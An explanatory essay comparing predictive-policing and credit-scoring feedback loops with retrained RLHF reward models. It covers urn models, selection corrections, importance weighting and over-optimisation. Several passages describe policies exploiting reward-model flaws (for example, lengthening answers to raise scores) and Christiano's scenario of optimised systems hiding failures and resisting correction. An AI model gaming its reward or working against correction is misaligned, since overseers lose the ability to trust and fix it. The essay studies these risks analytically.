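# Where policing and lending feedback loops fail as analogies for retrained AI reward models

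## The two kinds of loop and why they are compared

In machine learning, a feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Police forecasting software directs patrols, and those patrols produce many of the crime records used in the next forecast. Credit scoring also creates a loop, because a lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them. AI companies create another when they train a language model to give answers that people prefer, collect new preferences about the new answers, and train again.

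Each loop relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people actually care about. Police use recorded crime as a proxy for crime, and lenders use the repayment record of approved borrowers as a proxy for the reliability of everyone who might apply. AI training uses a score that predicts human preference as a proxy for the quality of an answer. People draw two opposite lessons for AI from policing and lending, and judging either lesson requires some detail about how the loops work.

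### Policing

The best-known forecasting program is PredPol, which the Los Angeles police and other US departments were using when Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed it in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). PredPol treats crime rather like earthquakes. An incident in one region raises the expected rate of further incidents there, and the effect fades with time. For region r at time t the forecast rate is

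λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the region's background rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, which occurred at times tᵢ. The constant θ sets how many "aftershocks" an incident generates, and ω sets how quickly they die away. The formula uses only the places and times of past incidents, not demographics or arrest profiles.

Each day the department sends officers to the regions with the highest forecast. The officers log the crimes they come across, which Ensign and colleagues call discovered incidents. Crimes that residents phone in are reported incidents. Both kinds go into the record used for the next forecast. A region without patrols contributes no discovered incidents, however much crime takes place there. So PredPol forecasts where incidents will enter the record, and a department that reads the output as a map of crime is also assuming that recorded incidents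 reflect where crime takes place.

### Lending

A lender starts with records of past borrowers, which show what it knew about each one at the time of application and whether they repaid. It fits a statistical model to these records, turns the model's predictions into scores, and approves applicants who score above a cut-off. Over the following months and years, the approved borrowers repay or default. The lender adds their histories to the records and refits the model.

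The mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes the best-known American version of the lending loop in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). In the 1950s Earl Isaac and Bill Fair devised what became the FICO score, using a formula that used only a person's finances, mostly debt load and bill-paying record. Credit companies can compare the model's predictions with actual defaults, and they adjust the model if people with high scores default more often than predicted.

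Refused applicants leave no record of whether they would have repaid. This problem is usually called selective labels, because outcomes are known only for the cases a decision let through. A lender that wrongly refuses a group of reliable people won't see the repayments that would reveal its mistake unless another lender accepts them. Decisions can also change the outcomes themselves. O'Neil gives the example of employers who screen job applicants by credit record. Someone who loses a job offer over late payments may fall further behind, which makes their record worse.

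### AI training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model already fine-tuned on answers written by people. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing outputs. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer.

Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source.

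From many such comparisons developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. The reward model gives each answer y a single number r(y). A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₁) − r(y₀)))

Two answers with equal scores should split the annotators evenly, and an answer one point ahead should win about 73 per cent of the time. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

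The reward model then scores the policy's answers in place of the annotators, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to raise those scores. No person has to read the answers during this training. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the starting model, as measured by the KL divergence between their outputs.

Even with the penalty, the policy drifts towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are less reliable. The score can go on rising after quality has stopped improving or begun to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. Iterated RLHF is a common remedy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a process in which developers repeatedly generate pairs of answers from the latest policy, collect preferences on them, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. They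 can pool the old preference data with the new or discard it, and they can restart the policy from the original model or continue from the latest one. In every case the process forms a feedback loop, because each reward model shapes the policy that supplies new training examples for the next reward model.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The analogy with policing and lending is easiest to state for pipelines that have one.

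### What the loops have in common

Ensign and colleagues call predictive policing an archetypal problem, by which they mean that it shows in a simple form what happens when an algorithm learns from results that its own predictions influenced. They put recidivism prediction, hiring, college admissions and lending in the same class, because in each the prediction determines which outcomes come back as feedback. A firm, for example, learns about job performance only from the people it hired. Their list does not include AI training on preferences. Iterated RLHF resembles the listed cases in that the policy's own outputs make up the new data, but the resemblance has to be argued step by step.

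A second line of comparison comes from economics. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) equates a badly specified AI objective with a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another who may not act in the first party's interests. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likens reward functions to contracts, which leave things out because a complete contract would be impossible or too costly to write. The paper argues that a perfect reward function is routinely out of reach for similar reasons. If that is right, some gap between proxy and goal is normal in all of these settings, and the interesting question is how people manage it.

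In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure. One of his examples comes from policing, where he contrasts reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. A department can reduce reported crimes without preventing any, for instance by reclassifying a reported rape as "unfounded", a practice that Laurel Eckhouse uses to detect manipulation in crime statistics. Christiano argues that institutions already favour measurable goals and that machine learning will strengthen this tendency, because it lets people try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that improve the measured result. If this goes far enough, he expects law enforcement that aims at fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security to suppress complaints and hide its own failures.

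Ensign and colleagues analyse a different fault. They generously assume that an officer who visits a district discovers crime at its true rate. Nobody in their model games the data, and the error comes entirely from where officers are sent. In Christiano's example, the error comes from pressure to score well on the measure. Retrained reward models could suffer from either fault or both, and an analogy that holds for one fault may fail for the other.

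### The two inferences

The pessimist's argument starts with a model that makes a mistake, perhaps because the early data were skewed. The model's decisions then determine where new data come from. Retraining treats those data as a fair sample, so they appear to confirm the mistake, and each further round adds to the apparent support. The argument is sharpest in the policing research. Ensign and colleagues cite a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, based on drug crime in Oakland, in which PredPol's predictions moved well away from the true rates and the program kept returning police to the same neighbourhoods. Using a mathematical model that represents the crime record as coloured balls in an urn, Ensign and colleagues prove that this can happen even between districts with similar crime rates. On the pessimist's reading, an AI company creates the same kind of loop when it retrains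 its reward model on its own policy's outputs.

Optimists emphasise how people responded to these episodes. Researchers noticed the policing error, and Ensign and colleagues found a way to filter the incident data that removed the runaway effect in their simulations. Credit companies compare scores with defaults and revise the formula. Optimists conclude that a proxy need not drift far from what people want if they keep checking and correcting it. The proxy can be imperfect throughout, provided that corrections arrive before the remaining error does serious harm. How much error is tolerable presumably depends on how strongly the system optimises the proxy, so an error that a bank could tolerate might be far too large for a strongly optimised policy.

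O'Neil's account of lending contains both inferences. She praises FICO scores for their clear feedback, relative transparency and regulation. She contrasts them with "e-scores", which marketing companies assemble from postcodes, browsing patterns and other loosely regulated data. A low e-score for someone from a poor part of Oakland brings worse credit offers and higher interest rates, which make the person's finances harder to manage. People whom the system misjudges rarely find out, and the company has no way to learn that it sent a valuable customer away. Both systems score people for lenders in the same country and the same decade. This suggests that "lending" is too broad a category to support either inference on its own, and that which one applies depends on the arrangements around a particular score, such as its feedback, transparency and regulation.

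Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, holds a position close to the optimist's. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he expected researchers to see problems coming and thought they could already iterate on the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing systems more capable than people. He was talking about AI development, not banks or police, but AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* records that historical case studies could change his mind about how the AI community would handle problems by default. For someone with that view, evidence of whether people repaired institutional loops is relevant.

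Christiano agrees with the optimist that people will overcome these problems "for a while" by recognising them, improving the proxies and imposing ad hoc restrictions. But he expects this to stop working as systems grow more complex, because correction becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and has to rely on its own trial and error, which again aims at something easy to measure. In his account, the optimised systems eventually work against attempts to fix them. Most of the essay concerns society at large, though Christiano adds that if progress is very fast, the same problems would occur inside an AI lab. He argues from mechanisms and offers no data on how soon correction would begin to fail.

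Formal work is also consistent with both views. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world, which has limited resources, and an AI system whose objective covers only some of those attributes. They derive conditions under which endlessly optimising any incomplete proxy drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. In the same model, letting the person update the proxy over time can lead to better results. Wolf and colleagues test experimentally whether iterated RLHF resolves over-optimisation, merely postpones it, or brings it back each round in a different form.

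### The claimed difference and how to test it

A pessimist about AI can accept the optimist's account of institutions and still deny that it applies to AI. On this argument, the institutional loops were slow enough for people to notice that something was wrong. People also produced the labels, since officers and residents recorded crimes, and borrowers repaid their loans or failed to. Outsiders could examine and challenge the systems. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's model on Oakland's crime data independently of the vendor, borrowers had a legal right to see their credit reports, and critics could turn to courts and public records laws. AI training, by contrast, can go through many rounds inside one company, with the policy tuned against a reward model rather than directly against human judgments. An error could therefore grow large before anyone with the power to object learned of it.

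This is a serious argument, but it combines several claims that could separately be true or false. They concern which cases get recorded, how hard the system optimises the measure, who makes the labels, how fast the loop runs, who outside can see it, and who can force a change. Each claim needs its own test, and the contrast could be wrong about policing and lending or about AI. PredPol issued forecasts daily, which is not obviously slow, and the people whom e-scores harmed had very little access to anything. Shah describes changes to an AI model's weights as slow and heavily constrained, because an adjustment made for safety has unpredictable effects on everything else the model must do. Filters outside the model are easier to update.

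A fair way to test each claim is to identify the condition that a correction relied on in policing or lending, then ask whether AI training meets it. For example, credit companies can adjust FICO scores by comparing them with defaults, because borrowers make or miss payments regardless of what the formula predicted. This correction relies on a supply of outcomes that the score did not generate. For a reward model, one would have to say what such an outcome is, who observes it, and how often.

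Under this test, a difference between the loops matters only if some correction depended on it. Ensign and colleagues' filter discards some discovered incidents, at rates calculated from how likely the software was to send police to each district. It depends on those probabilities, but would work equally well without a court, a critic or a slow schedule. The dispute procedure for credit reports instead requires a person who knows the file exists, can read it, and has a legal right to challenge its contents.

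## Which cases enter the record, and how to correct for it

When earlier decisions determine which cases enter a record, statisticians' standard remedy is to estimate each case's chance of being included and adjust for it. Policing is the clearest worked example of both the problem and the remedy.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues imagine a precinct with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the mix of colours represents the crime record so far. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour, but it never adds a ball for the area the officer didn't visit that day.

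Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of red balls settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. This value need not be 50 per cent. If the urn starts with one of each, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 80 red and 20 black, the final share will probably be near 80 per cent red, and further patrolling will not reveal that the areas have the same crime rate.

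Now give A a crime rate of 10 per cent and B a rate of 11 per cent, meaning the chance that a visit turns up a crime. Let p be the share of red balls. On any day the chance of adding a red ball is 0.10 × p, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.11 × (1 − p). Among newly added balls, the ratio of red to black is therefore

(0.10 / 0.11) × p / (1 − p)

which is always ten elevenths of the ratio already in the urn. If the urn is evenly split, new records divide 47.6 to 52.4 in favour of B. That tilts the urn towards B, so the next records divide a little more unevenly, and the process has nowhere to stop until red's share reaches zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn ends up sending every patrol to B with probability 1. Patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4 per cent there.

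The proof describes a limit, and with rates this close the urn approaches it very slowly. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the number of red balls grows as the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. For A's share to fall from a half to a tenth, the number of black balls would have to grow about 31 billion times over. No police department will log that many crimes, so over any realistic period the starting record matters much more than the one-point difference in rates. The share would change faster if the gap in rates were wider or if old balls were removed from the urn. Removing them keeps the urn small, so each new ball has a larger effect on the share. PredPol does the equivalent by discounting older incidents and by training only on a recent window.

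Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with forgetting on drug-crime data from Oakland. They paired the area with the most recorded incidents first with the runner-up and then with a randomly chosen area. Based on past records, the three areas started with 609, 379 and 7 balls. Estimates of actual drug use gave much closer daily rates of 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents. At those rates, the busiest area should get 56.7 per cent of patrols against the runner-up and 61.0 per cent against the random area. When the urn was updated only with discovered incidents, the busiest area's share rose to 100 per cent in both comparisons over 1,000 simulated days.

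When they replaced the urn with PredPol's own algorithm, they trained it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents and repeated a one-year simulation 300 times. The forecast shares fluctuated wildly between runs and did not settle on the correct values. Complete lock-in on one area is thus a finding about the urn, not the software. PredPol's forecasts were unreliable when it learned only from discovered incidents, which is a serious but somewhat different fault.

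### What residents' reports change

Reported incidents come in from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Every day then adds some balls of each colour on average, so neither colour can dwindle to nothing. Ensign and colleagues derive where such an urn settles. If discovered and reported incidents get equal weight and the areas have rates of 10 and 11 per cent, A's share x solves

x² − 22x + 10 = 0

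which gives 46.4 per cent, against a correct share of 47.6. Putting the Oakland rates through the same formula sends about 60 per cent of patrols to the busiest area where 56.7 would be right, and about 66 per cent where 61.0 would be right. These are errors of three to five points, a long way from sending everyone to one district.

Some error remains because discovered incidents are still added to the reports, and they come disproportionately from whichever area gets more visits. A department could remove this error by ignoring discovered incidents, but it would then depend entirely on residents' reports. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime at its true rate, and they suspect that this assumption makes their results on mixed reported and discovered incidents look better than they should. When they ran PredPol's algorithm on mixed data, it seemed prone to runaway feedback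 even with a large number of reported incidents.

The strength of the loop therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. Victims usually report burglaries, whereas police mostly find drug possession by looking for it.

### The repair

Suppose an officer visits area A 90 times and area B 10 times over 100 days, and finds a crime on a fifth of the visits to each. The record will contain 18 crimes in A and 2 in B, and someone who reads it as a map of crime will think A is nine times worse. The department can correct for this by discarding a share of each area's records equal to that area's share of the visits. It then keeps 10 per cent of A's records and 90 per cent of B's, which leaves an average of 1.8 from each area and correctly shows that the rates are equal.

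In the urn model, the department corrects the record by drawing a second ball whenever an officer finds a crime, and adding the new ball only if the two draws have different colours. If p is the share of red balls and the crime rates are 10 per cent for red and 11 per cent for black, the daily chance of adding a red ball is 0.10 × p × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a black one is 0.11 × (1 − p) × p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 whatever the urn contains. Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to PredPol's input data without changing the software, and the forecasts then fluctuated around the correct shares, though they were still quite noisy. When a record mixes discovered and reported incidents, the filter applies only to the discovered ones, so the department has to know which records came from patrols and which from phone calls.

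The filter in the example wastes most of the data, keeping fewer than 4 of the 20 records. Survey statisticians have a method that keeps all of them, called Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which divides each observation by the probability of making it. A's 18 records become 18 / 0.9 = 20, and B's 2 records become 2 / 0.1 = 20. The estimates are again equal, but B's depends on only two records. Each counts as ten, so if the officer had found three crimes in B instead of two, its estimate would have risen from 20 to 30.

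The correction becomes noisier as visits become rarer, and if nobody visits an area there is nothing to weight. Ensign and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing each day's patrol at random, in proportion to the forecasts, so that every area has some chance of a visit. Police using PredPol instead went to the places with the highest forecasts. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US police and sheriff's departments and found that about a tenth of census block groups received no predictions. Officers presumably still went to those places when residents called, but a department would struggle to estimate how likely they were to be there.

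The repair also depends on the assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate once they arrive. If officers search harder in A, so that 20 per cent of visits there produce a record against 10 per cent in B, the same filter leaves 1.8 records for A and 0.9 for B even when the areas are identical. The filter adjusts for how often officers visit an area but cannot adjust for how they behave there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is noisy and skewed by area and by type of crime. They write that without the true-rate assumption, runaway feedback would remain a problem and their solutions might stop working.

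### From simulation to deployment

The Oakland data came from an earlier and better-known study, *To Predict and Serve* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared the city's 2010 drug arrests with an estimate of where people there used drugs. Lum and Isaac built the estimate from a national health survey and a simulated population matching Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

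They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each location. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups. This part of the study involved no feedback, because the forecasts reproduced the skew already in the police records but had no effect on the data.

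Lum and Isaac modelled feedback in a separate simulation. They assumed that police would observe 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places then grew wider than it had without the extra crimes. Nobody measured the assumed 20 per cent increase in Oakland. The software's effect there could not be measured either, because the city decided in 2015 not to buy it, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

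PredPol's defenders made the more basic objection that the company did not forecast drug crime. Motherboard reported that PredPol left out drug offences and arrest data. Sean Malinowski, the Los Angeles police officer who worked with its developers, said arrests were left out to prevent a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In the urn model, these omissions are themselves a correction, because the company tried to exclude discovered incidents instead of filtering them.

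Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys measure drug use without relying on police data. Their data also included incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and she argued that crime reports have gaps too, because neighbourhoods differ in how readily people call the police. PredPol's Jeffrey Brantingham partly agreed, telling Government Technology in *Predictive Policing Using AI Tested by Bay Area Cops* that reporting bias was unavoidable but that he considered the public's reports the most reliable data available.

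The exclusion also depended on agencies following the company's advice. The Markup found nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. The company's chief executive replied that it advised agencies against including such offences, but agencies made their own decisions.

The best experimental evidence on the other side is in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which uses data from an earlier randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers in each division received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm drew the map on some days and a crime analyst drew it on others, and the officers did not know which. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

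The ethnic mix of arrests barely changed. In Southwest division, Black people made up 66.4 per cent of recorded arrests among the three groups studied on analyst days and 67.3 per cent on algorithm days. Across the three divisions, the differences were well within the range expected from chance. But arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 102 to 208 in Southwest. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also contained far more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions, and lower on algorithm days in Foothill, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9.

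The trial compared an algorithm with a human analyst, so it could show at most that the software was no worse than the practice it replaced. The study itself states that it gives no guidance on whether arrests were biased to begin with. It is also a weak test for a feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated at random from day to day and crimes recorded on either kind of day went into the same police records. If the algorithm had slowly distorted those records, the distortion would have affected both the analysts' maps and the algorithm's later forecasts, so comparing the two kinds of day would have missed it. The Markup points out that PredPol's founders conducted the study, though anyone can check its arrest counts.

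A forecast can influence the record only if officers act on it, and evidence from working deployments outside the trial suggests that they often didn't. The Markup obtained arrest data from 11 departments and found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to fewer than 2 per cent of predictions, according to the available logs, which may be incomplete. The Markup also found that in at least 84 per cent of the departments, the most heavily targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. The targeted areas also tended to be places where police already made more arrests.

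That pattern fits Lum and Isaac's first exercise, in which skewed records produce skewed forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence for their second, in which the skew grows. Simulations have shown that PredPol's algorithm can produce a runaway loop if officers follow the forecasts and the crimes they discover are used to make the next forecasts. None of these studies found such a loop in a working police department, but the departments released so little data about patrols that one would have been hard to detect.

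### Lending

A police chief who wonders about a neglected district can send someone to look, but selective labels leave a lender no such cheap check.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply, the lender approves 6,000, and 5 per cent of those default. The 4,000 it refused might have defaulted at a rate of 10 per cent or 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, the lender is turning away a lot of good business, but its repayment records would look the same in both cases. Those records also give a poor picture of bad borrowers in general. Banasik's *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* explains that a scoring model can learn to recognise bad risks only from those the lender approved by accident, who are unlikely to look very different from good ones.

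The inexpensive response is reject inference, a family of methods that estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. One method fits a model to the approved borrowers and extrapolates it to everyone else. Another, which the industry calls augmentation, gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused ones. If the lender approved one in five applicants of some type, each approved applicant counts as five. The arithmetic is the same as in Horvitz–Thompson weighting, with loan approvals in place of patrols.

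These methods need no extra loans, but they depend on an assumption. Augmentation assumes that approved and refused applicants who look alike on file would have repaid at the same rate. Suppose a loan officer refused someone because of an odd interview answer that the file doesn't mention. The approved lookalikes will then make that applicant seem safer than they were. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for sample selection often cannot deal with selective labels effectively even when there are no unrecorded factors. One obvious difficulty, as with the unvisited district, is that if a lender refuses everyone of a certain type, there are no approved lookalikes to weight.

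Banasik and Crook (2017), in *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, cite earlier research suggesting that models built without data on refused applicants are worse at estimating and predicting repayment. It is hard to establish which correction works best, because the test requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Banasik and Crook use an unusual sample in which the lender had accepted virtually every applicant, so they could compare the models' predictions with what borrowers actually did. Comparisons on other loan data have not consistently favored one method.

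The expensive response is to approve some applicants at random. If the lender in the example grants loans to 200 of the 4,000 people it would normally refuse, it can treat each as representing 20. Suppose 30 per cent of them default, each default costs $5,000, and each repaid loan earns $500. The lender loses $300,000 on 60 defaults and earns $70,000 on the other 140 loans, so the experiment costs $230,000. It gives an estimate of the default rate to within about plus or minus six percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many loans and cost about four times as much. The figures are invented, but they show why lenders rarely do this. The borrowers who default are also left with debts they can't pay and a default on their credit record.

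### Reward models

An RLHF reward model is also trained on a selected sample, because the answers in its comparisons usually come from the policy before reinforcement learning began. As the policy changes during training, those comparisons become less representative of the answers it gives.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a sampling problem and correct it with importance weighting. The method goes back to the old comparisons and gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the weight is

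w = [π_new(y₁) × π_new(y₂)] / [π_old(y₁) × π_old(y₂)]

where π_old(y) and π_new(y) are the probabilities that the old and current policies assign to an answer. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one of the answers and equally likely to write the other, the pair counts three times. The annotators' verdict does not appear in the formula, because the method assumes that people would judge the same pair in the same way whichever policy wrote it.

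Giving more weight to the relevant comparisons helps because a reward model cannot fit human preferences perfectly everywhere. Training trades accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others, and the weights favour accuracy on the answers the policy now gives. In principle, the developers should recalculate the weights and retrain the reward model after every small update to the policy. That would take far too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. They train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model on the reweighted comparisons, and then continue training the policy. They also change the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the starting model.

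The method needs no new labels and appeared to work well. The main experiments used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges and measured how often it rated the policy's answer above a reference answer. On a summarisation task with Pythia 1B, a small open language model, this win rate was 62.9 per cent for the standard method and 73.6 per cent for the new method after three stages. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the figures were 64.9 and 79.8 per cent. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at three or four points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial language model, supplied both the labels and the final judgements on summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

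It is less clear how much of this came from the weighting. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a version that moved the KL anchor but kept the original reward model. The win rate was 59.6 per cent for the standard method, 67.5 for the moved anchor alone, and 68.6 for the full method after two stages and 71.7 after three. About two thirds of the final gain appeared without any reweighting. The remaining gain is encouraging but not secure, because each figure comes from a single run, and results varied by two or three points when the main Pythia 1B experiment used three runs.

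The weights can also become very large. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If the current policy is just 5 per cent more likely to write each token of a 100-token answer, it is about 130 times as likely to write the whole answer. For a pair of such answers, the weight is about 17,000. A handful of comparisons would then dominate the training, much as a single record from a rarely visited district could swing the crime estimate. Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to a small power. Their main experiments used 0.001, which reduces a weight of 17,000 to about 1.01. Flattening makes the method stable but removes most of the correction that the theory calls for. Powers up to 0.03, which flatten the weights less, also beat the standard method, but not by a larger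 margin.

### How far the repairs carry over

A developer has some advantages over a police department or a bank in correcting for which cases enter the record. Horvitz–Thompson weighting requires the probability of observing each case. A police department has to estimate this probability, and a bank whose loan officers use their own judgement may not know it at all. A language model assigns an exact probability to everything it writes, so a developer who kept the old policy can calculate the weights. This works only if the developer knows which policy produced each answer. Ackermann and colleagues say their method does not yet handle preference data gathered from other policies.

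The developer can also fill gaps directly. If the old policy almost never gave a certain answer, the developer can generate that answer and ask an annotator to judge it, without lending money or sending a patrol. The developer pays for the annotator's time, but the price doesn't rise because the answer is bad, whereas a bank loses money on bad loans. An AI company can therefore afford the equivalent of random patrols and random loan approvals on a scale that would ruin a bank. For example, it might have annotators compare answers from several different models, or answers that the current policy is unlikely to give. Iterated RLHF relies on the same ability to generate answers and have them judged, since each round collects fresh preferences on the latest policy's answers.

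Reweighting old comparisons works less well in AI training than in the urn. Ensign and colleagues expect their filter to extend beyond two regions, but they warn of technical difficulties once the probabilities become much smaller. A language model has far more possible answers than a city has districts. Standard language models give every answer some probability above zero, which satisfies the formal condition for importance weighting. In practice, an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not appear in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, and reweighting cannot supply the missing comparison. Which comparisons are missing also changes during training, because each improvement to the reward model changes the policy and therefore which answers the reward model has to judge. In the urn, crime rates stay fixed while the department learns them.

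None of these repairs makes the labels more accurate. Ensign and colleagues tested their filter in simulations where officers discovered crime at its true rate. Ackermann and colleagues tested their method in experiments where the model that labelled the comparisons also judged the results, so the labels were correct by definition. If annotators tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model will learn that preference even from a perfectly balanced sample of their choices. Importance weighting could make the problem worse if the policy has begun to give confident wrong answers, because it would give extra weight to the comparisons the annotators got wrong.

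## How hard the measure is optimised, and what retraining repairs

A lender could correct perfectly for its missing cases and still have errors in its scoring formula. The harm those errors do depends on how hard someone optimises the score. Police forecasts and credit scores rank places and applicants that already exist, so they mostly pass on errors in their data. RLHF trains a policy over hundreds or thousands of steps to write higher-scoring answers, which also moves the policy towards answers the reward model overrates.

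### Ranking a fixed pool

Ranking is a mild form of optimisation. Some applicants get high scores because they are reliable and others because the formula overrates them, and a lender that approves from the top of the list favours both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. An applicant's expected quality is then

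score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(noise))

where V stands for variance. If the noise has half the variance of quality, an applicant who scores 3 has an expected quality of 2. The lender gets less than the score promised, but applicants with higher scores are still better on average. If the score has only this kind of error, selecting harder on it can't make the results worse.

Policy training creates a more serious problem because the policy drifts towards answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length. The policy will then keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. A bank is less exposed to this problem because it can only choose among the people who apply.

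KL divergence gives a rough measure of how hard each system optimises. A lender that approves the top 6,000 of 10,000 applicants shifts the pool by about 0.5 nats. Picking the best of 1,000 answers shifts a model's output by about 6 nats, and some of the reinforcement learning runs described below exceed 200. These figures exaggerate the difference, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than picking the best of several answers does for a similar amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing KL across methods for this reason. Even so, the lender's 0.5 nats is very little optimisation.

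### When borrowers optimise the score

The pool of applicants changes once people learn what raises their scores. In the United States, for example, a credit card holder can add authorised users, who may use the account but aren't liable for the debt. FICO scores had counted these accounts since 1989, so people could benefit from a spouse's or parent's good record. Credit-repair websites then began charging people with poor credit to be added to strangers' accounts, a practice known in the trade as piggybacking. According to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, the account holders generally took a cut of the fee and the customers did not get a card.

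After major lenders complained, Fair Isaac (now FICO) said in June 2007 that the next version of its score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts (Inman, 2007). This would have closed the loophole, but it would also have penalised spouses and children who used the accounts legitimately, a group that Electronic Payments International put at about 50 million people.

Fair Isaac reversed the decision in 2008, before it released the final version. Several banks had told the company that they relied on FICO scores to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to consider a spouse's credit history in some assessments. American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* reported that the reversal would delay the new score by at least a few months. The company couldn't simply exclude strangers and still count spouses. *Credit Where None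 Is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that creditors generally reported all authorised users to the credit bureaus without indicating which were spouses. Fair Isaac instead announced a technique that it said would reduce the effect of deliberate tampering while letting genuine users keep the benefit.

It is unclear how much damage piggybacking did. Avery and colleagues found that it could raise scores materially, particularly for people with thin or short credit histories. FICO ran simulations to support a Federal Trade Commission case against a credit-repair company, and found that adding clean, established accounts to low-scoring files rarely lifted them into the 700s quickly. FICO has an interest in showing that its score is hard to manipulate, but both findings could be right, since someone with almost no record presumably gains more from a rented account than someone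 with many missed payments.

Piggybacking worked because the score relied on a correlation that held only in ordinary use. A woman who uses her husband's well-run account probably shares his finances, so the account is some evidence about her. Someone who rents use of a stranger's well-run account gets a higher score without becoming more likely to repay. Deleting the feature would also have removed real evidence, and Avery and colleagues found that this might make scoring models less predictive. AI developers have a similar problem with length and formatting, which sometimes improve an answer but can also be exploited by a policy.

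Institutional measures inherit errors from their data, but borrowers also look for errors, and companies sell what they find. This search took a lot of work, because someone had to think of renting out accounts, recruit the account holders and find customers willing to pay. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a single training run scored about 307,000 answers, and the algorithm adjusted the policy after every 512 of them. In this way, a policy can exploit a flaw that no one has noticed.

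### The over-optimisation curve

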